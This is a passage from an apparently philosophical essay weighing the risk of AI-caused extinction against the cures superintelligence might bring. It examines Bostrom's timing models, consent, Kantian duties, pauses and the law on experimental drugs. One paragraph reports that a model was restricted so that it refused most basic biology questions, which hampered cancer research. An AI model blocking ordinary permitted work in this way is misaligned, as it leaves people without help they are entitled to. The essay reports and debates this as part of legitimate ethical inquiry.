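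One might object that the young deserve priority because the old have already had their share of life. Bostrom considers the view that years after about seventy add little to a life, which would make the best launch date much later. He rejects it because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it, and superintelligence might remove both. He also cites a study that suggests hospital patients aged 80 and over value the time they have, since more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

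The prospect of cures and longer lives is the most appealing part of the case for building, because the benefits would go to people with urgent needs. But the old would gain from a gamble in which the young have much more to lose.

### Counting deaths

Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. With 8.2 billion people in the world, a 10% risk of killing everyone amounts to 820 million deaths on average, as many as now occur from all causes in about 13 years.

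Suppose a delay would remove the risk completely and a successful launch would end nearly all other deaths. Launching now with a 10% risk would then lead to fewer expected deaths than waiting only if the wait lasted more than 13 years. The threshold is 16 months for a 1% risk and 66 years for Irving's 50%.

Counting deaths can give a different answer from counting years of life, partly because a count of deaths needs a time limit. Everyone dies eventually, so without a limit, never launching would look as bad as a launch that was certain to kill everyone. Over the next ten years, about 620 million people would die without superintelligence, against an expected 820 million from a launch with a 10% risk. Someone who considers only that decade should refuse to launch. But Bostrom's count of years favors launching, by 1,260 years to 40, because it includes the centuries that follow.

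The counts also differ because some deaths take away more years of life than others. If the benefit is 1,400 years of life, someone who dies of disease during a delay loses about as much as someone killed by AI, so it makes sense to simply count deaths. But suppose the cures would add only ten years to each life. Those who die during the delay then lose ten years each, whereas those killed by AI lose those ten years plus the 40 they would have had anyway. A 20-year delay would mean more deaths than a 10% risk of catastrophe (1.24 billion against 820 million) but less than a third as many lost years of life. The delay would have to last about 66 years before it meant more lost years than the launch.

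A third difference arises because Bostrom's model simplifies by using a constant 2.5% annual risk of death. Applied to the whole world, that would mean about 205 million deaths each year, more than three times the actual number. The model gets the average length of life roughly right, but most real deaths come late in life, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than it implies.

If the risk is 10% and a year of research would reduce it to 9%, waiting that year would avoid 82 million expected deaths from AI. At the actual death rate, about 62 million people would die of other causes in the meantime, so it is worth waiting. With the model's figure of 205 million deaths, it would be better to launch at once. Using the actual death rate would also lengthen many of the shorter waits in the table. For an initial risk of 20%, the eight months in the first row would become roughly ten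 years. The death rate will rise as the world's population ages, but 62 million is the better figure for decisions about the next few years.

So Bostrom's strongest conclusion, that launching can be better than never launching even at a high risk, still holds after this correction, but his preference for very short delays holds up much less well.

### Whose operation it is

The patient in Bostrom's analogy has severe heart disease. Without surgery, he might live for several more months, with a small but growing chance each day of a fatal heart attack. Surgery might kill him immediately, but if it succeeds, he will live many more years in better health. Most people would think it reasonable for him to have the surgery, even if the risk is high.

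However, the patient accepts the risk for himself. A company that launches superintelligence is more like a surgeon who operates on everybody in the hospital, including visitors, without asking them, because the operation would improve the average person's prospects. Some would be glad of it, but others are young and healthy, or would rather wait for a better surgeon.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that the patient presumably has the final say, but that one can still analyse the choice to help him decide. He thinks one can study the consequences of launching at different times without settling who ought to decide. He also expects the actual decision process to fall short of the moral ideal.

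This defence of the analysis is fair, but it means that the analogy is no answer to the charge that developers impose a risk on people who have not accepted it. Häggström's complaint that the paper does not discuss consent therefore still stands.

Doctors sometimes rely on what a patient would agree to, for instance when he is unconscious and will die if they wait for him to wake up. A builder might argue similarly that everyone would agree to the risk from AI if they understood how much they stood to gain. But most of the people whom AI endangers are awake, and there is time to ask them. They probably would not all agree, either. The child in the earlier example would be right to refuse a 50% risk for twenty extra years, and some people do not want to live for centuries.

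The analogy works better against the idea that leaving things as they are is harmless. A patient who refuses surgery may well die of his illness, and someone who votes for a ban on superintelligence should admit that people who could have lived may die. Whether the ban would wrong them is a separate question, because a disease can kill someone without anybody violating their rights.

### Killing most people for certain

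Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom defines the probability of doom as the chance that AI kills everyone or, more generally, the expected share of humanity that dies in the launch. His simple model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people.

A machine that killed 97% of humanity, chosen at random, and let the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years would give each person a life expectancy of 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they have now. By the simple model's standard, switching it on would be better. Almost everyone would call that mass murder. If it is monstrous to kill 97% of people for the benefit of the rest, it is hard to see why a 97% chance of killing everyone would be any better. It seems worse, because the machine at least leaves some people to have children and carry on what humanity has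 started.

Bostrom answers that the simple model shows only that, on certain assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any risk below 97%. He never meant it to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model leaves out risk aversion and how benefits and harms are distributed, and he wrote the later versions to account for some of what it omits.

That deals with the number, but much of the objection still applies, because launching can also be optimal at high risk under the later models. Suppose the initial risk is 50% and research removes 5% of it each year. If only years of life count, the best time to launch is when the risk is still about 32%. By the footnote's reasoning, launching then is virtually the same as killing nearly a third of humanity to give the others very long lives.

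Bostrom also replies that the machine would leave some people dead and others with enormously long lives, and that people who care about equality may object to this even if everyone had the same chance beforehand. He further suggests that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the consequences are the same.

The last reply is right, and Kant would have agreed with it. The machine works by killing people, while a company that builds superintelligence hopes that nobody will die. But the reply relies on a consideration outside the model, that how people come to die matters as well as how many do. Once Bostrom allows this, he cannot exclude the objector's duty not to impose deadly risks, which also concerns how people come to die. The phrase "allowing progress to continue" may describe a government that decides not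 to intervene, but an AI company builds the system and switches it on.

### Future people and other ends

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are already alive, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. This view leaves out the loss of all future generations, which many people think is a large part of what would make extinction so terrible.

Including future people changes the results greatly. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, compares the risk of launching superintelligence with the other dangers humanity faces while waiting. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and added that selfish actors who care about their own survival should accept a higher risk. A few percent is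 still a serious risk, but far below the levels that are often acceptable in Bostrom's models.

Even a modest concern for the future can make a difference. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, with an initial risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, someone who thinks only of their own life expectancy would launch after about nine years, at a risk of 19%. Someone willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy for later generations could wait almost twenty years, when the risk would be about 6%.

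Bostrom treats the person-affecting view as one part of a more complicated ethics, and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies on its own. He does not claim that the view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He also observes that governments spend much more on present citizens than on people who may live in the distant future. That seems true, but a government can care much less about future generations than about its own voters and still think it would be a catastrophe if there were no future generations.

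A Kantian has a different reason to be dissatisfied with the model. Beneficence concerns people's ends, so it is not obvious that anyone owes help to people who may never exist, since they have no ends for others to share. But living people have ends that go beyond their own years of life. Parents want their children to grow up, a scientist may care whether anyone continues her work, and others want to live in a world they understand. A calculation in years of life leaves out these ends, even when it adjusts the years for quality.

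Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their families. He argues that grandparents might prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people might prefer an earlier one for their parents' sake, so these preferences roughly cancel out. He responds to the complaint about understanding the world by saying that AI could help by explaining it better. He leaves the wish that humanity should not end to a separate analysis of how to minimise the risk of extinction, which he may do in future work. This is a considerable omission in a case for risking extinction, because parents care about more than how long each member of their family will live. A catastrophe would kill parent and child together and destroy nearly everything else that either of them cared about.

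The model also leaves out some possible outcomes. It assumes the benefits reach everyone and that death is the worst that can happen. If a small group controlled superintelligence, most people might get neither cures nor freedom, and some might suffer fates worse than death. But Bostrom notes that an AI with the wrong aims might not kill everybody, in which case the tolerable chance of such an AI would be higher than his figures suggest.

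### Short pauses and permanent bans

Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He treats the launch date as if someone could choose it, but nobody controls it and different people want different things. He also admits that the best date could be much later if ordinary medicine, or AI short of superintelligence, made progress against ageing. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years for superintelligence, since most people now alive could expect to live to see it.

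He nevertheless lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and achieve nothing, so that people would refuse to pause again when it mattered. It might drive the work into secret or military projects. Hardware might keep improving in the meantime and cause a sudden, more dangerous leap when the pause ended. Governments might build an oppressive system of control to enforce the pause.

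Bostrom is more sympathetic to short pauses late in development, when researchers have the finished system to work with. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use up its lead on extra precautions, because the pause ends on its own when a competitor catches up. He also thinks that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, the two countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle.

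His greatest fear about a longer pause is that it could become a permanent ban. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an economic reason to expect this. The post attributes the recent pace of AI to a surge of investment that depends on momentum and market sentiment. If a pause broke that momentum, it would be hard to restart, and only slow improvements in computer chips would keep AI advancing. The post concludes that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

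This part of the case matters because the large numbers in Bostrom's paper come from comparing a launch with no launch at all. If a pause lasted for ever, everybody now alive would lose the chance of a much longer life. If it lasted ten years, about 620 million people might lose that chance, and the other 7.6 billion or so could have the same benefits at a lower risk. But a slump in investment need not be permanent, because investors who believed that superintelligence could cure ageing would have good reason to return once it was safe to build.

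## The case that halting AI wrongs the people who need it

Someone who dies of cancer in the third year of a ten-year pause gets nothing from the safer superintelligence that arrives in the tenth. Supporters of AI development have complained on behalf of such people for years. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and he called the deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". AI executives now often make a milder complaint, which the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* (2026) sums up as the view that anyone who wants to slow AI down "is essentially letting people die".

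Accusing someone of murder is very different from accusing them of letting someone die, because murder violates the victim's right to life, while letting a stranger die may violate no right.

Andreessen's accusation of murder covers any slowdown, including the one Amodei supports. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve its successors. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that wants to slow AI down much further, estimates that this wait would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by roughly three and a half to five months. About 20 million people die of all causes in four months. If slowing AI were murder, Amodei would be proposing mass murder, and so would anyone who makes a drug company finish its trials. Hardly anybody believes that, so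 the complaint has to be more exact about what a halt does to the people who need AI.

### The patient's complaint

Suppose a woman of fifty has motor neurone disease, which gradually paralyses people and usually kills them within a few years. In two years, a company would have built a superintelligence that would have cured her, but her government has just joined an international halt. She will probably die before the halt ends. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, and Lifland thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small.

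Beneficence does not normally give anyone a right to a particular person's help, so she has a better complaint than that nobody is helping her. Engineers were willing to help, she wanted them to, and the government stopped them by threatening to punish them. She asks for nobody's money or labour, only for the government to stop interfering. The government also never asked her before making a decision that will lead to her death, and the farmer has the same complaint against the AI company. She would gladly take her own share of the risk, since she has so little to lose.

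If she is right, the supporters of AI can also appeal to a perfect duty, because a duty not to obstruct a rescuer forbids a definite act towards a definite person. The priority claim would then not answer her argument, since it ranks perfect duties above imperfect ones but does not rank perfect duties against each other.

Her story depends on the assumption that superintelligence would cure her in time. On the podcast, the physician Emilia Javorsky argues that superintelligence could not solve cancer in the way the companies describe, and that they are using a false promise to justify a dangerous race. If the same is true of motor neurone disease, a halt would deprive the patient only of the hope of a cure. But the case for building superintelligence is also much weaker if no cures are coming. It is therefore fair to assume that the patient would be cured and ask whether a halt would still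 wrong her.

### Declining to build and withholding a cure

A halt might happen because developers decide not to build. Coxon did something like this on a small scale when he resigned from Anthropic. If the patient has a claim against him, she presumably also has one against every gifted programmer who became a musician, which is hard to believe. Coxon can also care about her illness and still refuse to treat it by building AI, which makes him unlike Kant's indifferent man.

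She might answer that the companies said they would cure people. But Amodei has made predictions about curing disease, and a prediction, unlike a promise, does not give anybody a right to see it come true. If a company took money from patients in return for a place in the queue, it would owe them something, but it still could not bind itself to endanger strangers for them. Some philosophers think that people have a strict duty to carry out an easy rescue, but that duty would not cover building a superintelligence, which is not easy.

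Suppose instead that a company has a safe, plentiful cure and refuses to let her have any. Most people would say that the company wrongs her, and a Kantian could agree, because it is hard to see what other helpful project could excuse the refusal. Calling this murder would still be odd, since the disease kills her and the company only fails to prevent it. If the company took the medicine away after she had started the course, it would be harming her much more directly.

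Andreessen's accusation gets much of its force from cases like these, where someone withholds or takes away a treatment that already exists. But the AI he describes was "prevented from existing", so no one has its cures to withhold, and a government that bans superintelligence takes no treatment away from a patient.

Bostrom prefers a pause between building the system and launching it, which would come closer to withholding a cure. The patient would know that a machine able to cure her was sitting idle, and her complaint would be more bitter. But she could not compare the machine to the safe medicine in the freezer, because it would be left idle for fear that it might kill everyone.

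### Holding back the lifeguard

A government that forbids willing developers to build does something different again. It stops somebody else from helping.

Philosophers distinguish doing harm from allowing it. A man who pushes a swimmer under the water does harm, while a man who stays in his deckchair as she drowns allows it. Suppose he instead holds the lifeguard back until the swimmer drowns. The sea still kills her, but he has done far more than fail to help. She would have lived if he had not been there, and she had a right to expect him to leave the lifeguard alone. The patient can say that her government is doing the same to her, which makes her complaint against a ban much stronger than any complaint against Coxon.

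However, it matters how the lifeguard meant to reach her. Suppose he was about to drive a lorry at full speed across a crowded beach. Somebody who takes his keys also prevents a rescue, and the swimmer may drown as a result, but that person does not seem to wrong her. She had no claim to a rescue that put the sunbathers' lives in serious danger. Although she may accept any risk to herself from a clumsy rescue, she cannot accept one for the sunbathers.

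Kant's view of coercion supports this answer. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he argues that the state may use force to stop an act that wrongfully restricts other people's freedom. He calls such force a "hindering of a hindrance to freedom". If developers would wrong the farmer by launching a superintelligence, a government that stops them is protecting her from that wrong, and the patient's right to be left alone with her rescuers does not cover the launch.

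The patient's complaint therefore cannot settle the dispute by itself, because the two sides disagree about the danger and about who may impose it, and the patient's illness, however terrible, answers neither question. Someone who already thinks that building superintelligence breaches a strict duty will see the developers as the man with the lorry, while someone who shares Franzen's confidence that a very intelligent AI would value humanity will see them as an ordinary lifeguard and think that a ban badly wrongs the patient.

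The patient's complaint does limit what a government may ban. A halt that also covered AI that endangers nobody, such as a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins, would keep help from her without protecting anyone. She can also demand evidence. Häggström thinks developers must show that their systems are safe, and the patient may equally ask the government to show that they are dangerous, since she will die if it is wrong. When the evidence is unclear, the heavier burden of proof seems to belong to the developers, because they would create the danger. But if the government has good evidence that the systems are safe and keeps the ban anyway, it cannot justify the ban to her.

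### Experimental drugs

American courts have heard a similar complaint. Abigail Burroughs, a student with cancer, died in 2001 at 21 after failing to get an experimental drug. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs, which sued the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that approves medicines for sale in the United States. The FDA normally requires three phases of human trials. Phase I mainly tests which doses are safe in a small number of people, so a drug that passes it may still prove useless or harmful. The Alliance argued that terminally ill adults with no approved treatment left had a constitutional right to drugs that had passed Phase I, if a company was willing to supply them.

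A trial court dismissed the case, but in May 2006 a panel of three appeal judges revived it by two votes to one. Judge Judith Rogers restated the panel's reasoning that November in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (Rogers, 2006). She explained that the patients had identified a liberty that the Constitution protects, and that the trial court had to decide whether the FDA's policy was narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The ruling did not give the patients access to the drugs, but the government would have had to give a very good reason for blocking it.

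All ten judges of the D.C. Circuit then reheard the case, and in August 2007 they ruled eight to two against the patients in *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach*. The Alliance had relied, among other things, on an old rule of American common law that someone who intentionally prevents another person from giving necessary aid is liable for the physical harm that results. The majority replied that the rule concerns aid that is necessary to prevent harm, and that nobody had shown these drugs to be safe, let alone effective. It also found no long American tradition of access to unproven drugs. The FDA therefore needed only a rational basis for its policy, and protecting patients from unsafe drugs was one.

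Rogers dissented, arguing that the patients were claiming a right to try to save their own lives. She found it startling that the courts protected decisions about marriage and children while this right was "left out in the cold". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2008.

The judges were deciding what the Constitution protects, not whether the patients had a moral claim. *Abigail Alliance, Fundamental Rights, and the Declaration of Independence*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, says the majority was plainly right about the law but calls it "abhorrent" that a government would deny dying people this way of trying to save themselves.

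Congress later took the patients' side in the Right to Try Act, which Donald Trump signed on 30 May 2018. The Act lets terminally ill people who have exhausted the approved treatments and cannot join a clinical trial ask a company for a drug that has completed Phase I testing. An older scheme, expanded access, requires the agreement of both the company and the FDA. Right to Try removes the need for the FDA's agreement, but a company may still refuse, and patients cannot sue it for refusing. Congress therefore decided that the government should not stop a company that is willing to help, but it did not give patients a right to that help.

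The patient with motor neurone disease draws this distinction when she blames the government and not Coxon. The Act also shows that many lawmakers who did not object to drug regulation in general found complaints like hers persuasive.

### A treatment that could kill the neighbours

The two cases differ in who bears the danger. An experimental cancer drug may poison the person who takes it, and the FDA's policy was meant mainly to protect that person. A competent adult can decline such protection. The policy also served later patients, because fewer people will join trials if they can get the drugs without them, and it then takes longer to learn what works. But a patient who stays out of a trial does not endanger other people's lives the way launching superintelligence would.

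Suppose an experimental treatment made from a live virus cures nine in ten patients, but the virus could escape and start a pandemic. A patient who signs a consent form accepts only the risk to herself. Few supporters of the Right to Try Act would want her to take the treatment at home merely because she had no other options left. They might let her take it in strict isolation if that made the danger to others tiny, but nobody yet knows how to contain a superintelligence that safely.

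The majority's other point, about missing evidence, applies more strongly to AI. Several dozen people may have taken a drug that has passed Phase I, but nobody has tested a superintelligence on people. Rogers could fairly answer that a slim and unproven chance is worth a great deal to a person with no other. That explains why the patient would take the gamble, but it doesn't give her the authority to choose it for the farmer.

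### Pauses that might never end

A ten-year halt is as bad as a permanent one for the patient, but not for a healthy twenty-year-old, who could outlive it.

At the end of November 2026, wolajacy warned that a pause would drive investors away and so probably become permanent. Three weeks earlier, Katja Grace, a researcher known for her surveys of AI experts, had judged the risk of a very long stop to be low in *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026). She compares people who worry about it to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case he can never get warm again. She argues that if superintelligence is so valuable, people will not forget about it. She also finds it strange to accept huge losses now to keep a later society from making the decision, as if that society would be less able to act than the present one.

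History offers examples for both of them. Many countries have banned human cloning and the editing of inherited genes, and it is unclear whether they will ever lift those bans. Biologists suspended some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, then resumed most of them under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar, California, the following year. They had strong reasons to resume, whereas few people have strongly wanted human cloning. A cure for ageing would be more like recombinant DNA, and probably far more popular. Grace seems to have the stronger argument as long as people remain free to change their minds.

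Not every plan leaves later generations free to end the halt. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes a family of proposals for a worldwide pause that supporters hope would last decades. They would use the time either to prepare for superintelligence, for instance by working on alignment or on ways to make people more intelligent, or to "fortify" the pause so that it could last indefinitely. Grace's trust in later generations is no reassurance if the founders of a pause have deliberately made it hard for those generations to end. Lifland, by contrast, wants to prevent dangerous AI until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely. That condition might never be met, but it does specify when the halt should end.

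The difference matters to a Kantian, who judges the maxim behind a halt. A government that means to wait until building is safe does not aim to deny anyone a cure, even if its successors keep the ban out of habit or fear. It should still guard against that danger by writing a review date into the ban. Once developers could build superintelligence at a risk they may rightfully impose, enforcing the ban would be like holding back an ordinary lifeguard, and whoever kept it in force would wrong the people still waiting.

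### A patient who would rather wait

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has more to gain from a cure for cancer than most people. At 20 she learned that she carried a mutation that gives her a very high risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. Soon afterwards she met Dario Amodei, a researcher who shared her hope of using AI to detect cancer and who became her mentor. In June 2026, at 35, she wrote in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, published in The Atlantic, that surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier. Carriers of her mutation have a one in four risk of breast cancer by 40, and her mother had the disease at 45. Pierson nonetheless found herself hoping for delays, and even that OpenAI's next big model would disappoint.

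Part of her reason is that she does not expect AI to cure cancer soon. AI has advanced fastest in fields such as chess, mathematics and coding, where a system can practise endlessly and get immediate feedback. Data about cancer come from slow laboratory experiments and clinical trials, and researchers cannot experiment freely on patients. She adds that scientists have not made full use of existing AI. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, won its makers a Nobel Prize but has not yet revolutionised drug development.

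Her other reason is that superintelligence would do much more than treat cancer. She writes that she would cheer for it if cures were its only result, but she thinks society needs more time to prepare for its effects on work, inequality, surveillance and war. Her example is the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5. Anthropic feared that people might use it to develop biological weapons, and at first stopped it from answering most basic biology questions, which made it less useful for cancer research than weaker models. A couple of days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down. Pierson takes this as evidence that institutions are not ready. A cancer researcher might instead see it as a small case of withholding a finished tool, and wonder whether the precaution was worth the loss to her patients.

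The essay is good evidence against the assumption that everyone who might need a cure wants AI to go faster. It is a weaker reply to the woman with motor neurone disease, whose illness nobody can stop. Pierson has a high risk of cancer, but surgery can reduce it, and doctors can treat many cancers if they find them early. Pierson also doubts that fast progress would bring the cure in time, so she is giving up less than her essay's title suggests. And she can waive only her own claim to a faster cure, if she has one, not other people's.

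Some of the harms she fears are also weaker grounds for a ban than the risk of extinction. One may take the lifeguard's keys to save the sunbathers' lives, but it is much more doubtful that one may take them because his lorry would put the beach's ice-cream seller out of work. Similarly, a halt meant only to protect jobs would be harder to justify to somebody dying of a disease that AI could cure than a halt meant to prevent extinction.

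### Does a halt use the sick?

The patient might also object that a halt sacrifices her for everyone else's safety and so treats her merely as a means.

A halt does not seem to use the sick woman as a means. Its purpose is to stop AI from killing people, and her illness contributes nothing to that. If she recovered tomorrow, the halt would work just as well, and the government would find it easier to defend. Her death is a side effect, like the deaths of the bystanders near the pilot's target.

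But the developers pass the same test, because their plan does not need the farmer either. Anyone who defends a halt on the grounds that it uses nobody therefore needs a further reason to accuse developers of using the people they endanger.

Some versions of both policies come closer to using people. Lifland wants the United States to pause research immediately, partly to signal to China that it is serious about a deal. Signals are more persuasive when they require sacrifice, and some of the sacrifice here would fall on patients. If a government wanted their deaths to demonstrate its resolve, it would be using them in a horrible way. Lifland does not propose this. China would be impressed that America had stopped trying to increase its lead, which America could do even if no American were ill. On the other side, a company might release a risky system to learn from the accidents. Its plan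 would depend on exposing the public to danger, and if the public had not agreed, the company would arguably be treating people merely as means. This objection does not apply to a company that launches a superintelligence hoping there will be no accidents.

In the ordinary versions, both sides need to add something about how people come to die. Opponents of building can point out that the farmer would die from something the company made, whereas the patient dies from a disease that the government did not cause. This difference is real but not enough, because a government that enforces a ban prevents a rescue, like someone holding back a lifeguard. Opponents also need the premise that nobody has a claim to a rescue that puts other people's lives at serious risk without those people's agreement. With both the difference and the premise, they can explain why a launch would wrong the farmer and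 a halt need not wrong the patient.

The builders can try to show that the risk is no greater than the ordinary risks people impose on one another, or they can get the consent of those they endanger. If they succeed at either, a ban would block a rescue they were entitled to attempt. More ambitiously, they might argue that disease and ageing are a disaster so great that rescuers may endanger bystanders to end it, the sort of exception Song allows. That exception is easiest to accept when the remedy is clearly a smaller threat than the disaster, as when firefighters blow up a house to save a city. Disease eventually kills everyone, but it has always left other people to carry on, while a failed launch might leave no survivors.

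Builders cannot break the symmetry by describing greater cures, because the size of a benefit does not show that the patient has a right to it at the farmer's risk. Without a better reply, they can appeal to the patient's need only as a reason of beneficence for building superintelligence, and they must argue that such a reason can sometimes override a strict duty.

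## Whether a strict duty always prevails over a wide one

Kant's best-known publication on whether beneficence can override a strict duty does not settle the question, although he is the obvious authority for the view that it never can.

### Duties and grounds

In the introduction to the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:224), Kant argues that a duty makes an act necessary. Two opposed acts cannot both be necessary, so someone who has a duty to do one cannot also have a duty to do the other. In the translation quoted in Cato Unbound's *Kant vs. White on Conflicts of Duty* (2016), he calls a collision of duties "inconceivable". Grounds of obligation can conflict, though. These are considerations that count towards a duty but may not produce one in a given case. When two of them conflict, Kant writes, "the stronger ground of obligation prevails", and the weaker one produces no duty.

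Kant does not say in this passage which ground is stronger or mention perfect or imperfect duties. Someone who believes the priority claim can add that perfect duties always supply the stronger ground. But the passage fits equally well with the British philosopher W. D. Ross's view that several "prima facie duties" may bear on a situation, that none has absolute weight, and that one has to judge which matters most in the circumstances. Timmermann (2013), in *Kantian Dilemmas?*, calls this Kant's only explicit discussion of moral conflict in his published writings, and finds it difficult to say in theory what makes some grounds stronger than others.

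Kant said more about this elsewhere. Salam has collected the evidence, most of it from notes on Kant's lectures. In one example, a man has set money aside to pay a debt when a friend who once helped him falls into distress. The creditor is rich and would not miss the money. Kant still says that the debt "binds absolutely", and that imperfect duties "always succumb to perfect ones". In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he distinguishes duties based on people's needs from duties based on their rights, and calls only the second kind essential.

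Kant almost certainly held that a strict duty always prevails over a wide one, though he seems to have been less sure of this in some extreme cases. He counts suicide as a breach of a strict duty. But he also describes a man bitten by a mad dog who feels the disease coming on and kills himself so as not to harm anyone in his madness, and he leaves open whether the man did wrong.

In any case, Kant's having believed something is not an argument for it.

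### Jim and the villagers

Saunders, Slater and Sticker (2024), in *Kant and Overdemandingness I*, present the priority claim as part of the standard reading of Kant. Its hardest test is a case from Bernard Williams, which Stohr (2011) uses to explain the issue in *Kantian Beneficence and the Problem of Obligatory Aid*. Jim comes across Pedro, who is about to kill twenty villagers. Pedro will let nineteen go if Jim kills one of them himself, but will kill all twenty if Jim refuses. The duty not to kill an innocent person is perfect, and saving lives falls under an imperfect duty, so by the priority claim Jim must refuse. Stohr accepts this as the Kantian verdict for the sake of argument, but she doubts that Kantians are committed to it or that Kant would have endorsed it. One reason for doubt is that the villager would die within minutes anyway, and in Williams's story the villagers are begging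 Jim to accept.

The best argument for refusing is that rights should protect people even when others would gain by violating them. If a man's right not to be killed lapsed whenever his death would save more people, it would protect him only when nobody had much to gain by killing him. Kant makes a similar point with the example of physicians who offer to spare a condemned criminal if he agrees to dangerous experiments and survives them, so that they can learn something useful to everyone. Without asking how many patients the experiments might save, Kant says that a court would reject the offer with contempt, because justice "ceases to be justice if it can be bought".

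The problem with the priority claim is that it applies to small duties as well as large ones. Stohr calls this priority a structural feature of perfect duties, which does not depend on how much is at stake on each side. If lying always breaches a perfect duty, as Kant held, even a trivial lie would be forbidden when it was the only way to save a life. Saunders and colleagues point out that Williams himself thought it was "probably right" for Jim to kill the villager. Williams objected to how utilitarians expect Jim to reach that conclusion.

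Salam finds nothing in Kant's division of duties to support the claim that strict duties always prevail over wide ones. The most promising candidate is latitude. There are usually many ways to help people and only one way to keep a strict duty, so it makes sense to keep the strict duty and help in some other way. But this only avoids the conflict. If every way of helping would breach the strict duty, latitude gives no reason to prefer either duty. Another argument starts from Kant's two tests. A maxim that breaches a perfect duty fails both, since nobody can will a law that they cannot even conceive, whereas a maxim of refusing to help fails only one. Salam answers that failing one test is enough to make a maxim wrong, and failing both does not make it more wrong.

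If the priority claim is true, and building AI with a 10% risk of killing everyone breaches a perfect duty, then the cures it might bring are irrelevant. In one way this is easier to accept than the verdict on Jim, because the farmer whom a launch might kill is not about to die. Bostrom's remark that everyone dies if nobody builds superintelligence makes humanity look rather like Jim's villager, but the villager has minutes left and the average person has forty years.

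Applying the priority claim to a risk of one in a million requires first deciding whether the strict duty covers so small a danger. A healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country has about the same risk of dying every twelve hours. If the duty does cover it, even ending all disease could not justify the launch. If it doesn't, a fairly modest benefit might be enough. Somewhere between one in a million and one in ten, there must be a level of risk at which a cure for every disease suddenly stops counting. A defender of the priority claim cannot use the size of the benefit to help set that level, since that would mean weighing the two duties against each other.

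### A promise and a drowning stranger

A much less dramatic case than Jim's can make most people doubt the priority claim. A man who has promised to meet a friend for lunch sees a stranger drowning in a canal on the way, and he will miss the lunch if he stops to help. Obviously he should stop. Kant's talk of grounds describes this well, because the promise is one ground, the stranger's danger is another, and the danger is the stronger of the two.

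Two replies can save the priority claim here. Stohr observes that the *Groundwork* condemns lying promises rather than broken ones, and the man did not lie, since he meant to come. One could also say that promises to meet for lunch contain an unspoken exception for emergencies. But neither reply works for debts. Salam imagines someone who must choose between repaying a penny to a rich creditor and giving £1 million to the poor. The creditor may insist on his penny, and what Kant says about the distressed friend implies that he should get it. Salam thinks the person ought to give away the million, or is at least permitted to, and it is hard to disagree.

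Salam proposes that a perfect duty sometimes overrides an imperfect one, and that in all other conflicts people are free to choose between them. This handles the penny case, but it seems to leave the man at the canal free to go on to lunch, which is surely wrong. A better view is that either ground can be the stronger one.

The difficulty that Timmermann mentions then becomes pressing, because if nobody can say what makes one ground stronger than another, the head of an AI company will have to judge for himself, perhaps with a fortune depending on the answer. Still, it plainly matters how much each person stands to lose, which at the canal may be a pleasant lunch for one man and his life for the other. It also matters whether anyone has a right at stake, and whether the person in need could get help in some other way.

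A launch with a 10% risk is very different from the canal case, because there are lives on both sides and the duty at stake is among the gravest there are. The canal case shows that some perfect duties give way to urgent needs, but not that the duty not to endanger billions of people ever does, and a builder who hopes to cure the sick would be endangering the sick too. A launch with a one-in-a-million risk seems closer to the canal case. Each bystander would run at most an extra twelve hours' worth of ordinary risk, while sick people might gain decades of life. Someone who weighs grounds can therefore allow the second launch and forbid the first, without needing a level of risk at which cures suddenly stop counting.

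A Kantian may object that some duties should not be weighed against others. Timmermann holds that grounds of obligation conflict only within ethics, and for Kant ethics excludes duties of right, which other people may enforce. The farmer's claim not to be endangered looks like a matter of right. But so does the creditor's claim to his penny, and refusing to weigh that claim against a competing duty seems absurd. If the farmer's claim should not be weighed, the reason must be what she stands to lose, not simply that her claim is a right.

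### Saving as many persons as possible

Cummiskey (1996) argues in *Kantian consequentialism* that Kant's own ideas about the value of persons lead to consequentialism, the view that people ought to bring about as much good as they can. If he is right, the division between perfect and imperfect duties has no special authority.

1. Most things are valuable only because rational beings choose them.
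2. Rational beings are the source of this value, and their own value does not depend on anything else.
3. People have a duty to promote what is valuable. Kant accepts this for happiness, and it would be odd to promote the lesser good and not the greater.
4. So people must promote the existence of rational beings, and the conditions they need in order to exist, before they promote happiness.
5. If killing one innocent person is the only way to save several others, this duty can require it.

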